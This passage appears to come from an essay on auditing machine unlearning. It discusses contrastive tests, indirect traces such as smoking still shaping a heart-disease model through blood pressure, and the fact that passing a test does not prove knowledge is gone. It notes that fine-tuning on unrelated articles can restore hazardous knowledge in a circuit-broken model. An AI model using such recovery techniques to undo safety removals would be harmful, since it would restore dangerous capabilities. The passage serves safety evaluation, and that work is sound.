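A failed contrastive test can also help a developer find the knowledge that remains. Mazhar and Galhotra (2026), in *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning*, argue that a good test should cover indirect traces, help the developer locate a failure, need few resources and work without access to the model's internals. In one experiment, they retrained a model that predicted heart disease without data on smoking, but smoking still influenced its predictions through blood pressure and body mass index. A test that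 looked only for smoking would have missed this. The contrastive test can detect such indirect links if its embedding model encodes them, and it returns the pair of items that caused the failure, whereas a lower bound of 80 on ε shows only that the unlearning failed.

Passing does not prove that nothing remains, as Mazhar and Galhotra acknowledge for their own tests. The corpus and output versions can detect only what a document or an answer expresses. An auditor can make the output version stricter by attacking the model first. For example, the circuit-broken model from *Deep Ignorance* might have passed at first, but it would probably have failed after fine-tuning on unrelated articles brought its knowledge back. The stricter test still covers only the attacks that the auditor tries.

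The embedding model also has to represent the concept well enough to detect indirect clues. A general model will detect the word "influenza", but it may not associate an obscure laboratory step with a weapon. The auditor could fine-tune the model on hazardous documents, as Bissias and colleagues did with pictures of the invented child, but this would create another model that contains dangerous knowledge. The fine-tuned model could not write instructions, but someone who obtained it could use it to search the scientific literature for the missing steps, so the auditor would have to keep it as secure as the original weights.
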